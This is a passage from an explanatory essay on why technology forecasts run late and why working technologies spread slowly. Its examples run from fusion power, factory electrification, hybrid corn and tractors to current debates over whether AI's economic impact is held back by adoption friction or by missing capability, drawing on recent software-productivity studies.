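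By February 2026 Waymo was giving about 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, and driverless taxis were also running in several Chinese cities. The forecast came true a few years late if it meant driverless taxis in some cities, but as of late 2026 it still hasn't come true if it meant a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could.

### Fusion power

Nuclear fusion releases energy by joining light atoms, as happens in the sun. Most reactor designs heat deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, to more than 100 million degrees and hold them together long enough to fuse. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that someone would find a way to release this energy in a controlled way within two decades.

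Later fusion forecasts depended on funding. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan that projected progress at five levels of funding. At the highest level, a demonstration power plant would run by about 1990. With a moderate increase in funding, the date would be 2005. If spending stayed roughly flat, the plan projected no fusion plant at all. In 1980 Congress passed a law that aimed for a demonstration plant around 2000, at a cost of about $20 billion over twenty years, or $1 billion a year. Congress never provided even half of that annual amount for fusion research during the period, and by 1996 the annual budget had fallen to about $240 million.

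The forecasts for 1990, 2000 and 2005 depended on funding that Congress did not provide, so they should not be counted as failed predictions. Of the funding levels in the 1976 plan, the one closest to actual spending was expected to produce no plant, and so far none has been built. Bhabha attached no condition to his forecast, and it was too early.

More money might not have produced a power plant on schedule, because fusion projects with large budgets have also run late. The main example is ITER, an experimental reactor in southern France funded by seven partners, including the European Union, the United States and China. When the partners signed their agreement in 2006, they expected the reactor to start operating in about 2016. Under the schedule its managers proposed in 2024, research operation would begin in 2034 and experiments with deuterium and tritium in 2039. Faulty welding surfaces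 and cracked cooling pipes caused part of the delay.

ITER is so large because heat takes longer to escape from a bigger volume of hot gas, so the traditional way to get more energy out of a machine of this type is to enlarge it. In 1997 the Joint European Torus in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power while using 24 megawatts to heat the fuel. ITER's designers are aiming for 500 megawatts from 50 megawatts of heating. But a machine this size takes decades to build, so engineers get few chances to learn from one and improve the next, whereas a software company can correct a mistake in days.

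Materials are a separate problem. Fusing deuterium and tritium releases fast neutrons that make the reactor's walls brittle by knocking atoms out of place. No laboratory can yet expose samples to as many of these neutrons as a power plant would produce over years of running. Tritium is also so scarce that a plant would have to make its own by surrounding the reactor with lithium, which nobody has yet done at the scale needed.

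The National Ignition Facility in California, which uses lasers to compress a small pellet of fuel, is a clear example of the gap between a demonstration and a product. Its managers had aimed for ignition by 2012. In December 2022, a pellet released 3.15 megajoules after the lasers delivered 2.05, the first time a controlled fusion experiment had produced more energy than reached the target. The demonstration succeeded, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. A power station would have needed about a hundred times the output just to match that electricity use, before counting losses in turning heat into power.

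Private companies are now pursuing fusion in parallel, and they have also set early dates. Lockheed Martin said in 2014 that it could have a prototype of a small fusion reactor in five years, and later dropped the project. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a spinoff of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses stronger magnets to build a much smaller machine than ITER, and has been aiming for net energy in 2027. Helion has agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028. The companies' designs differ enough that one may work where another fails, but all those that burn deuterium and tritium need walls that can survive the neutrons. As of late 2026, no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid.

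### Missing complements and better rivals

A technology can also meet its designers' targets and still not be worth buying. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg spent much of his career on two reasons for this, one of which is a missing complement, such as a second invention that nobody has made yet. Physicists built the first laser in 1960, and Rosenberg liked to recount that lawyers at Bell Labs had doubted it was worth patenting because they saw no use for it in telephones. It became important to telephone companies only after other researchers developed glass fibre clear enough to carry its light over long distances. A transatlantic cable of the 1960s carried 138 calls at a time, and the first fibre-optic one, laid in 1988, carried about 40,000. A forecaster in 1960 would have had to predict the fibre as well as the laser's effect on telephones.

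The other reason is that old technologies improve when new ones threaten them. In *Factors Affecting the Diffusion of Technology* (1972), Rosenberg gives the sailing ship as an example. Steamships were making regular Atlantic crossings by 1838, but early engines burned so much coal that it took up space that could have carried paying cargo. Meanwhile, shipbuilders made sailing ships larger and faster and gave them iron hulls. For decades, sailing ships still carried much of the long-distance trade in bulky goods. A forecaster in 1840 who compared future steamships with the sailing ships of the day would have expected the change too soon.

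Fusion has the same problem. Its early advocates expected to compete with coal, oil and conventional nuclear power. A plant that opens in the 2030s will also have to compete with solar panels and batteries, which have become far cheaper since then. The remaining work can therefore grow even as engineers make progress, because the product has to beat whatever customers can buy when it goes on sale.

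### More researchers for the same progress

Forecasters can also go wrong by assuming that the same effort will keep producing progress at the past rate. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the pace of improvement in several fields with the number of people working on it. In their best-known case, Moore's law, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. They estimate that research effort across the American economy has to double every 13 years to keep growth at the same rate.

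Their calculation treats the output of ideas as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. Transistor counts grew by about 35% a year throughout, so they treat that output as constant. With 18 times as many researchers producing the same output, each must be about one eighteenth as productive.

The result depends on what counts as one idea. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that an idea might add a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage. A chip gained over a million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971, so by that measure each researcher had become about 64,000 times more productive. They also object that Bloom and colleagues define an idea differently in different fields, using percentages for chips and crops but years of life saved for medicine. Bloom and colleagues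 acknowledge that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways have been a more accurate title.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, avoid that choice by counting patents. Using 45 years of data on American firms, they find that a given amount of research now produces more patents, and that firms whose patenting grows still become more productive at a fairly steady rate. Only the growth that patents do not account for has declined. Patents vary enormously in value, so a rising count is weak evidence that ideas are as easy to find as before, but it suggests that the economic slowdown may have causes outside research.

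For someone predicting a date, how one defines an idea matters less than the number of researchers. The chip industry kept to its schedule while employing many more people. A forecast that extends such a trend for another twenty years assumes that companies and governments will keep adding researchers at a similar rate, or that something else will do the researchers' work. Support can also shrink, as it did when the US cut its fusion research budget.

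## Why does a technology that works take decades to spread?

American factory owners could buy reliable electric motors from the mid-1880s, but at the turn of the century steam engines still supplied about 80% of the power that drove their machines. Ninety years later, firms were buying computers in large numbers, yet productivity, the output an economy gets from its labour and equipment, was growing very slowly. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) used the delay in electrification to explain this slow growth, arguing that electricity had disappointed people in the same way. Motors gave a factory little benefit until its owner rebuilt the factory around them.

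### Electric motors in factories

Electricity is a *general-purpose technology*, one that most of the economy uses and that prompts further inventions. Factories first used it to drive machinery in about 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling power, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983), the history on which David drew. The table shows the share of American factories' mechanical power that came from electric motors. It combines Devine's figures with those in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright 1999) and *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David 2000).

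| Year | Electric share of factory power |
|---|---|
| End of the 1880s | under 0.5% |
| 1899 | just under 5% |
| 1904 | about 11% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | 78% |

Electric motors took about 36 years to supply half of the power used in factories. Homes adopted electricity no faster at first, and only 3% had electric light in 1899. Devine still calls the factories' switch from steam to electricity perhaps the fastest and most complete change in American energy use between 1880 and 1930.

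A typical factory in 1880 ran on one steam engine or water wheel, which turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Other belts ran through holes in the floors to drive the storeys above, and fire could spread through the holes. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and if the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

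The first factory owners to install large electric motors put them where the steam engines had been. They kept the shafts and belts, and in some textile mills a single motor drove more than a thousand looms. The change helped mills that could now draw power from a distant river, but the work inside went on as before.

In the 1890s some factory owners began dividing their machines into groups, each with its own electric motor and a short shaft, so that one group could stop while the others ran. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so the saving was at most about 0.75% of total cost (0.25 × 3%). Owners who considered only the saving on coal had little reason to adopt electricity quickly.

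The large gains came from giving every machine its own motor, which engineers called unit drive. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, so materials moved faster and over shorter distances. Overhead cranes could travel where the shafts had been. The roof no longer had to support shafting, so builders could put up lighter, single-storey factories. Workers could also change one section without shutting down the rest. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. The reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, so the true gain may have been smaller, but even a third of the reported gain would have been worth many times the saving on coal.

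By 1904 most observers expected unit drive to take over for nearly all large tools, and one enthusiast, G. S. Dunn, was confident that even very small machines would "soon" have their own motors. Yet group drive remained common through the First World War and still had vigorous defenders in 1926.

David and Wright attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked. The owner of an existing factory has already paid for it, while a new one has to earn back the cost of building it. For example, an existing steam-driven factory might cost $100 to run for each batch of goods, while a new electric factory would cost $85 to run plus $25 a batch to recover the cost of construction. The owner would keep the steam factory, because switching would raise the cost of a batch from $100 to $110. A newcomer has to build a factory either way. If a new steam factory also cost $25 a batch to build,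 its total would be $125, so the newcomer would choose electric. The new technology therefore spreads gradually, as firms expand and old buildings wear out, even if everyone agrees that it is better.

Electricity also had to become cheaper. Rates fell substantially in real terms only after 1914–17, as utilities built large central power stations and connected wider areas to them. Political changes helped by freeing utilities from most regulation by individual towns. In the 1920s power was cheap and investment was strong, so firms built new plants designed around unit drive.

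Productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups. Electric motors were one cause and higher wages were another. Relative to other prices, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier, mainly because the war and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe. David and Wright argue that expensive labour and electrification reinforced each other, which makes it hard to say how much of the surge electricity would have produced alone.

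### Two models of the S-shaped curve

The electric share of factory power follows an S-shaped curve over time. It is nearly flat at first, then rises steeply, then flattens again as few steam-driven factories remain. The economist Zvi Griliches (1960) found the same shape in the spread of combines, corn pickers, pickup balers and forage harvesters on American farms. The two main explanations for this shape differ on why people who haven't adopted a technology are waiting.

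In the contagion model, people adopt a technology after learning about it from someone who already uses it, much as they catch a disease. Adoption is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and slow at the end because there are few people left to convince. If p is the share of eventual users who have adopted, then

dp/dt = b × p × (1 − p)

where b measures how quickly users win over others. Solving this equation gives the logistic curve:

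p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the time at which half have adopted.

With b = 0.5 a year and a starting share of 1%, adoption at first grows by 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about half a percentage point a year. The share reaches 10% in just under five years and 50% in a little over nine, when it is growing by 12.5 points a year. It passes 90% after about thirteen and a half years, when growth has slowed to 4.5 points a year. At the initial pace, reaching the other 99% would take two centuries, so a forecaster who extends the first few years in a straight line will be much too pessimistic. Extending the steep middle instead leads a forecaster to expect the last users too soon.

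In the threshold model, each user adopts a technology only when the gain exceeds that user's cost, even if everyone knows about it from the start. Suppose a tractor saves a farmer $5 an acre each year and costs $1,000 a year to own. It then pays only on farms of more than 200 acres. Suppose also that farm sizes follow a bell curve with an average of 160 acres and a standard deviation of 40, and that the tractor gradually gets cheaper.

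| Yearly cost of the tractor | Smallest farm on which it pays | Share of farms that buy one |
|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | 240 acres | 2% |
| $1,000 | 200 acres | 16% |
| $800 | 160 acres | 50% |
| $600 | 120 acres | 84% |
| $400 | 80 acres | 98% |

The cost falls by the same amount at each step and no farmer learns from another, but the share of farmers who have bought the technology still follows an S-shaped curve because most farms are medium-sized.

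Paul David had used a model of this kind in 1966 to explain why farmers in the American Midwest took up the mechanical reaper in the 1850s, some twenty years after its invention. Alan Olmstead objected in 1975 that neighbours could share a reaper or hire one, so a farm's size mattered less than David assumed.

If the contagion model is right, a demonstration or an advertising campaign will speed up adoption. In the threshold model, neither has much effect, and people who haven't adopted the technology will wait until it gets cheaper or better, or until their circumstances change.

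### Hybrid corn

Both models produce an S-shaped adoption curve, so economists can't use its shape to choose between them. They have to compare places and check whether adoption starts earlier or moves faster where users have more to gain.

*Hybrid Corn* (Griliches 1957) compared how American states adopted a type of seed that gave farmers noticeably higher yields. In Iowa, the share of corn acreage planted with it rose from about 10% to about 90% in roughly four years during the 1930s. Alabama's farmers had hardly begun using it when Iowa's had almost finished switching. Griliches fitted a logistic curve to each state and to smaller districts within states, summarizing adoption in each area by when it began, how fast it rose, and the level at which it stopped.

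The starting dates depended largely on the seed companies. A hybrid that does well in Iowa may do badly in Alabama, so breeders had to develop different hybrids for different regions. Griliches called hybrid corn "the invention of a method of inventing" for this reason. Companies went first to places where farmers grew a lot of corn close together, because they could expect more sales there for the same spending on breeding and marketing. Alabama therefore started late mostly because companies had not yet supplied suitable hybrids, rather than because its farmers were slow to learn.

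Farmers in places where hybrids added more to profits switched faster once suitable seed was on sale, and more of them eventually switched. This supports the threshold model, because simple contagion doesn't explain why speed would depend on profit. But both models could be partly right. News of a large gain probably travels faster than news of a small one, and a farmer may want to see a neighbour's crop before believing a salesman. When the sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross interviewed Iowa farmers in 1941, many said they had heard of hybrid seed years before planting it, often from a salesman, but that neighbours had done more to persuade them.

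Griliches later noted that time was essentially exogenous in his curve. Adoption in each area rises as the years pass, and nothing in the curve explains why a farmer would change his mind in one year rather than another.

Sutch argues in *Adoption of Hybrid Corn* that hybrid seed had no clear economic advantage as late as 1936, after the first farmers had already planted it. He credits much of the early adoption to a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture under Henry Wallace, who had founded a hybrid seed company. Many more farmers switched after hybrids withstood the droughts of 1934 and 1936 better than ordinary corn. If Sutch is right, persuasion and luck mattered a good deal at first, and profit became the main motive as breeders improved the seed.

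### How long countries wait

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, used two centuries of data on 15 technologies in 166 countries to estimate how long after an invention each country began using it. The average lag was 45 years, but it varied widely across countries and technologies. Steam and motor ships took more than a century on average, while personal computers and the internet took less than twenty years.

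The average depends somewhat on the sample. Comin and Hobijn put it at 47 years in a 2008 draft. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization that added newer technologies, found an average of 41 years for 31 technologies in 139 countries.

The 45-year average lag runs from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country. Everyday use takes longer, because the technology must still spread from its first users to everyone else. But the average also includes many poor countries. Most of these technologies came from rich countries, which also adopted them first, so a forecaster interested in the United States or Japan should expect them to arrive much sooner than the average suggests.

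Newer technologies have had shorter lags, but part of this trend may come from the data, which end in the early 2000s. Countries that had not yet adopted a recent technology by then may be missing from its average, which would make its lag look shorter. Another comparison suggests that diffusion has sped up, however. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' levels of use have converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. In separate work, Comin and Hobijn attribute the faster spread since the Second World War to countries becoming more alike in education, openness to trade, type of government and the earlier technologies they had.

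Comin, Hobijn and Rovito also found that technologies no longer follow a logistic curve once one counts how much each adopter uses them. A farmer who buys one tractor and a farmer who buys ten both count as adopters, but the second has adopted more. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) therefore estimates separately when each of 25 technologies arrived and how intensively it was used. In the World Intellectual Property Organization's study, developing economies used the technologies they had adopted only about half as intensively as advanced economies did.

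### The productivity J-curve

A technology can be spreading on schedule while economic statistics make it look like a failure. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain how in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), which they wrote partly with AI in mind. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology spend heavily on redesigning jobs, training staff and working out new methods. National statistics count a new computer as an investment but miss most of this spending.

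For example, a firm with 100 employees might make 10,000 units a year. It buys new software, and ten of the employees spend the next year reorganising the work around it. The other 90 make 9,000 units, so measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten have produced something of lasting value. The following year all 100 return to production using the new methods and make 11,500 units, so measured productivity is 15% higher than at the start. That overstates the firm's improvement, because part of the increase is the return on the reorganisation, which nobody recorded as an investment. On a graph, the dip and the later rise look roughly like a J.

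Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that after correcting for the hidden investment that went with computers and software, American productivity at the end of 2017 was about 16% higher than the official figure. They infer the size of that investment from the stock market, where investors may value a firm's computers at much more than the firm paid for them. The difference may reflect the training and methods that make the computers useful. But it may also reflect a dominant market position or overly hopeful investors, and then the correction would be too large.

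David pointed out in 2000 that the statistics miss some gains to customers, such as being able to book a flight by telephone at any hour. He thought it plausible that computers would eventually raise productivity as electric motors had, because American firms in the late 1980s were about as far along with computers as factories had been with electricity around 1900. American productivity growth did pick up in the second half of the 1990s, but it slowed again after about 2004. In David and Wright's account, the growth that began with electrification in the 1920s lasted into the 1970s.

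People can also use the J-curve to excuse a technology that will never be useful. A useless system lowers productivity too while staff struggle to install it, so during the dip the official figures look the same whether or not the technology is useful. An investor who is told to be patient needs other evidence, such as whether the firms that reorganised first are already outperforming their rivals.

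### Soccer balls in Pakistan

The explanations so far have treated each firm as one person weighing costs against gains. But the people who would have to use a new technology may lose from it even when the firm would profit. David Atkin, Azam Chaudhry and colleagues studied such a case in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017).

In Sialkot, a Pakistani city that makes a large share of the world's hand-stitched soccer balls, cutters use a metal die to stamp five-sided and six-sided panels out of sheets of artificial leather. Researchers developed an inexpensive die that fits more of the five-sided panels onto each sheet. They estimated that it would lower a typical firm's costs by about 1%, a worthwhile saving in an industry where profit margins average about 8%.

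"Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption" (Atkin et al., 2017) describes an experiment with soccer-ball makers in Sialkot, Pakistan. In 2012, researchers gave 35 randomly chosen firms a new cutting die that wasted less synthetic leather, and showed them how to use it. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had adopted it. Most firms paid their cutters by the piece and gave them nothing for saving leather. The new die slowed the cutters down at first, so they would have earned less while the owner kept the savings. Some cutters told the owner that the die didn't work well, and owners often believed them.

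The researchers then divided the firms at random into two groups. In one group, they offered a cutter and a printer at each firm a one-time bonus of about a month's pay for showing the owner that they could use the die. Five more firms in this group adopted it. None did in the other group, which received only a reminder of the benefits and the offer of another demonstration.

The numbers are small, but the researchers chose the firms at random, so the experiment is better evidence of what caused the delay than the histories of motors or corn. The owners could have paid such a bonus themselves. Atkin and colleagues suggest the owners didn't because they weren't sure the die was worth it, and they would naturally have asked the cutters.

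### Tractors without friction

The most serious objection to explaining slow adoption by friction, such as habit, ignorance or a lack of credit, comes from the farm tractor. American farmers had almost no tractors in 1910 and took about half a century to adopt them fully. Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, reproduced this slow spread with a model in which farmers know everything they need to know, can borrow freely and switch as soon as switching is profitable.

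The model has farmers choose between tractors, horses and hired labour according to what each costs and how much work it does. Manuelli and Seshadri fed in the historical changes in tractor quality, wages, and the prices of horses and mules. Changes in tractor quality and wages explain most of the delay, and wages mattered more. Tractors kept improving throughout the period, so the machine a farmer turned down in 1920 was much worse than the one he bought in 1950. Farming with horses takes a lot of labour, because people have to feed, harness and drive them, and they work more slowly than tractors. Horses therefore stayed competitive while labour was cheap. Farm wages fell during the Depression but rose sharply in the 1940s, and that rise made horses uncompetitive.

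Slow adoption may therefore be the right choice at the prices of the time. A farmer who kept his horses in 1925 could have understood tractors and still calculated that one would lose him money. Training or publicity would not have changed that result. He needed a better tractor, and the lack of one is a technical shortfall, even though tractors had been on sale for years.

Gross's *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* also supports this view. Early tractors could do only a few jobs and suited only some crops. Farmers who needed those jobs done adopted tractors quickly, while the rest had to wait until manufacturers developed more versatile machines. A national average hides this because it combines fast adoption on farms where the tractor was useful with almost none on farms where it wasn't.

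A model without friction can match the historical record, so the slow spread of tractors doesn't prove that farmers faced obstacles. But the match doesn't rule obstacles out. The historian Sally Clarke concluded in 1991 that many Midwestern farmers in the 1920s had enough land to make a tractor pay but were short of credit or unwilling to risk the debt. She also concluded that government support for farm prices and lending in the 1930s helped them buy one. Local evidence like this can reveal obstacles that don't show up in a national adoption curve.

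The owners in Sialkot were losing money that they could have saved by spending a month's wages. Owners who kept their steam-driven factories instead of electrifying were avoiding a real expense, and on David and Wright's account the switch often wouldn't have been profitable. Old equipment slows the spread of a new technology, but an owner who keeps using it isn't necessarily making a mistake.

People inside an industry can misjudge how fast a technology will spread as easily as outsiders can. Rahul Kapoor of the Wharton School and Ron Adner of Dartmouth College studied ten successive technologies for printing circuits onto computer chips, introduced over about forty years. Kapoor told Knowledge at Wharton that each performed better than its predecessor when it appeared. The industry planned for them to reach the mainstream in three to five years, but they usually took twice as long, and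 many never got there. Kapoor and Adner attributed most of the delay to the two causes Rosenberg had described, missing complements and improvements to the old technology. These delays occurred even though the chip industry had money, expert buyers and better products, and no catastrophe stopped its work in those four decades.

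## Is AI's economic effect held back by friction or by missing ability?

Large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text, can now write working software and pass professional exams, but they have raised company profits much less than one would expect from those abilities. The cause could be friction, as with electric motors in factories, or the tools may still be unable to do most of what employers pay people to do. The difference matters to forecasters because firms overcome friction slowly, one at a time, whereas a single new model could bring a missing ability to every customer in the same week.

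### Three views of the delay

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its large economic effects to take decades. They distinguish the stages of invention, product and diffusion, but treat a person's or firm's decision to adopt a product as a separate step. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so progress in the laboratory can't speed up the rest. They think this would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

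Some limits come from safety. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Other limits come from habit. According to a survey they cite, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so developers have to learn by trial and error in each industry, and sometimes in each firm.

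Narayanan and Kapoor's "speed limits" include missing ability as well as friction. One of their examples is a tool from the health-software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tests had given it part of the answer. If a hospital refused to buy this tool, the cause was a technical shortfall rather than slowness to adopt.

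Radiology is harder to classify. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan points to projections that radiology will grow for decades. The projected growth apparently isn't based on any identified skill at which radiologists beat AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. It's also possible that radiologists have such a skill but nobody has measured it.

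Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, rejects the view that slow diffusion explains AI's limited economic effect. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he calls such explanations "cope", an excuse for models that lack the necessary abilities. If an AI could learn a job as a person does, he argues, firms should adopt it faster than they hire people. Firms hire people all the time, although it's hard to tell good candidates from bad and a mistake is expensive. An AI worker could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, share what it learned with its copies, and come already vetted. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and AI companies were earning a tiny fraction of that, so Patel concludes that the models were nowhere near as capable as those workers.

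Patel thinks AI models lack the ability to learn on the job. A biologist once told him that her work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher who was there replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel thought this reply missed the problem. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and every job contains many small tasks like this one. A person picks them up while working, but building a separate training process for each would cost more than it saved.

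Patel's comparison with hiring overlooks the delays that many skilled immigrants face. He quotes the writer Steven Byrnes, who asks how they manage to join the economy immediately. But a foreign doctor may spend years on exams and supervised practice before treating patients alone, and that delay is poor evidence of the doctor's ability. Employers also know roughly where they stand in law when an employee makes a mistake, but they have much less experience with mistakes by an AI.

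Ethan Mollick, who studies management at the Wharton School, replied to Patel that much of what makes firms work is unwritten. An AI could read every file and still not know whose approval really matters or which official procedure everyone ignores. A new employee learns these things by watching and asking, so on Patel's argument, an AI that can't do the same is missing an ability. The two may be describing the same problem, which is friction if firms have to write this knowledge down before AI becomes useful, and missing ability if AI ought to learn it unaided.

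Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a position in between. Patel put his objection to him in a February 2026 interview titled *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei agreed that nobody yet had what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", but insisted that diffusion also takes time. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, though not instantly. His example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which is easy to set up and which a programmer at a large company has no technical reason to put off using. Yet individual enthusiasts and start-ups adopt new products many months before a large food seller does, because the food seller has to satisfy its lawyers and security staff, justify the cost, and organise a rollout to thousands of people.

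This comparison is better evidence of friction than most because both customers can buy the same product. However, Amodei sells that product, and he gave no estimate more precise than "many months".

### What each view predicts

Slow results so far fit all three views, which differ about what would happen once an AI could do a whole office job. Narayanan and Kapoor would still expect decades of adjustment, because every industry would have to develop its own applications and change its own rules. Patel would expect firms to buy such an AI almost at once, but he thinks it is one or two decades away. He expects AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year in 2030 without having automated all knowledge work. Amodei gives roughly even odds that the ability will arrive within one to three years. He thinks trillions of dollars in revenue could follow a year or two later, and doubts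 that it would take as long as five years. All three views allow for years of delay without a disaster.

Amodei is fairly confident about when the technology will be ready but much less sure when customers will pay for it, and Anthropic's spending plans show how seriously he takes this uncertainty about diffusion. The company has to order data centres a year or two ahead. He said that if it bought enough computing power for $1 trillion in annual revenue and took in $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

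If friction is the main obstacle, a business with money, a willing owner and few old systems should already get large gains from AI, whereas if ability is missing, it will go on hiring people. Patel has spent years trying to build AI tools for his podcast. He said the models might do a seven-out-of-ten job on a task such as finding the best clips in a transcript, but he still hires people because he can't help a model improve over time as he could an employee. One podcaster's experience is weak evidence, but he is an enthusiast running a small business, so it is hard to see what friction would be stopping him.

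### Many users, modest profits

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. The share of American firms telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. If that share follows a logistic curve and every firm eventually adopts AI, then *b*, the rate at which users win over others, is about 0.38 a year. At that rate, half of firms would be using AI by the end of 2029 and 90% by about 2035. These estimates are rough, because two survey results can't establish a curve and the ceiling may be well below 100%.

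As with tractors, counting adopters doesn't measure how much each one uses the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about a popular comparison between generative AI and the personal computer. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while the PC reached 20% after three. But a PC was expensive, and its owners may have used it for many more hours.

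McKinsey's survey of August 2026 comes closer to measuring results. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The managers surveyed were reporting on their own companies, and McKinsey sells advice on AI. Several causes could also explain why the share didn't change. Firms may still be reorganising, as in the productivity J-curve, or the agents may not do the work well enough. Rivals may also have bought the same agents, so that firms have to pass the savings on to customers to compete.

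AI companies' revenue has grown much faster. Amodei said that Anthropic's rose from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that the annualised figure had passed $65 billion by the end of July. This is the pace we would expect if Amodei is right, and it is hard to explain if AI is spreading very slowly. But revenue measures only what customers spend, not the economic gains that Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is about.

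### Inside one software company

Software is the best place to look for those gains, because AI is strongest there and programmers' tools record what they do. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double their output within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the main version. The company did not limit what its engineers could spend on AI tools, so neither money nor reluctant management held them back.

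Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Very little changed when the target was announced. The researchers estimated that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46, by comparing each developer with their own earlier record and with colleagues in the same month whose use of AI had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as the developer used it more.

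The true effect could be smaller, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them, and productive people may use them more. Two stricter methods put the average effect at about 14% and 18%, but neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

A gain that builds up over months could come from friction easing as people learn a new way of working, or from the much better models that came out during the same months. The researchers tried to separate the two causes and could not. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, a month with no new model, they found as large an effect as for the real release dates.

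The age of the code mattered too. AI raised output by 44% in repositories (where a project's code is stored) created since 2022. In older ones the estimate was 12%, which could be due to chance. Older code may slow programmers down, much as old buildings slowed the electrification of factories, or AI may just be worse at understanding older code.

The clearest obstacle was code review. The company's pull requests tripled while its number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by people fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

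### From code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar bottleneck among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by 40%. The increase was 140% with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180% with agents that work alone. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases (versions packaged for users) by 30%.

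Their explanation is that people still do the later stages, and extra code is a poor substitute for them. In their model, if the output of one stage grows by a factor *A* while human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

Here θ measures how strongly the next stage responds to a small increase in the material it receives, and ρ depends on how easily that material can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. An elasticity below 1 means that the material and human effort are hard to substitute for each other.

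If θ is 0.5, for example, a 180% increase in commits makes *A* 2.8 and the next stage produces about 24% more. With an infinite supply of code, that stage would still produce only 26% more. So after the 180% increase, a programmer already has nearly all the benefit of faster coding, and needs help with reviewing, testing and deciding what to build. The formula ignores that programmers can shift some of the time they save to those stages.

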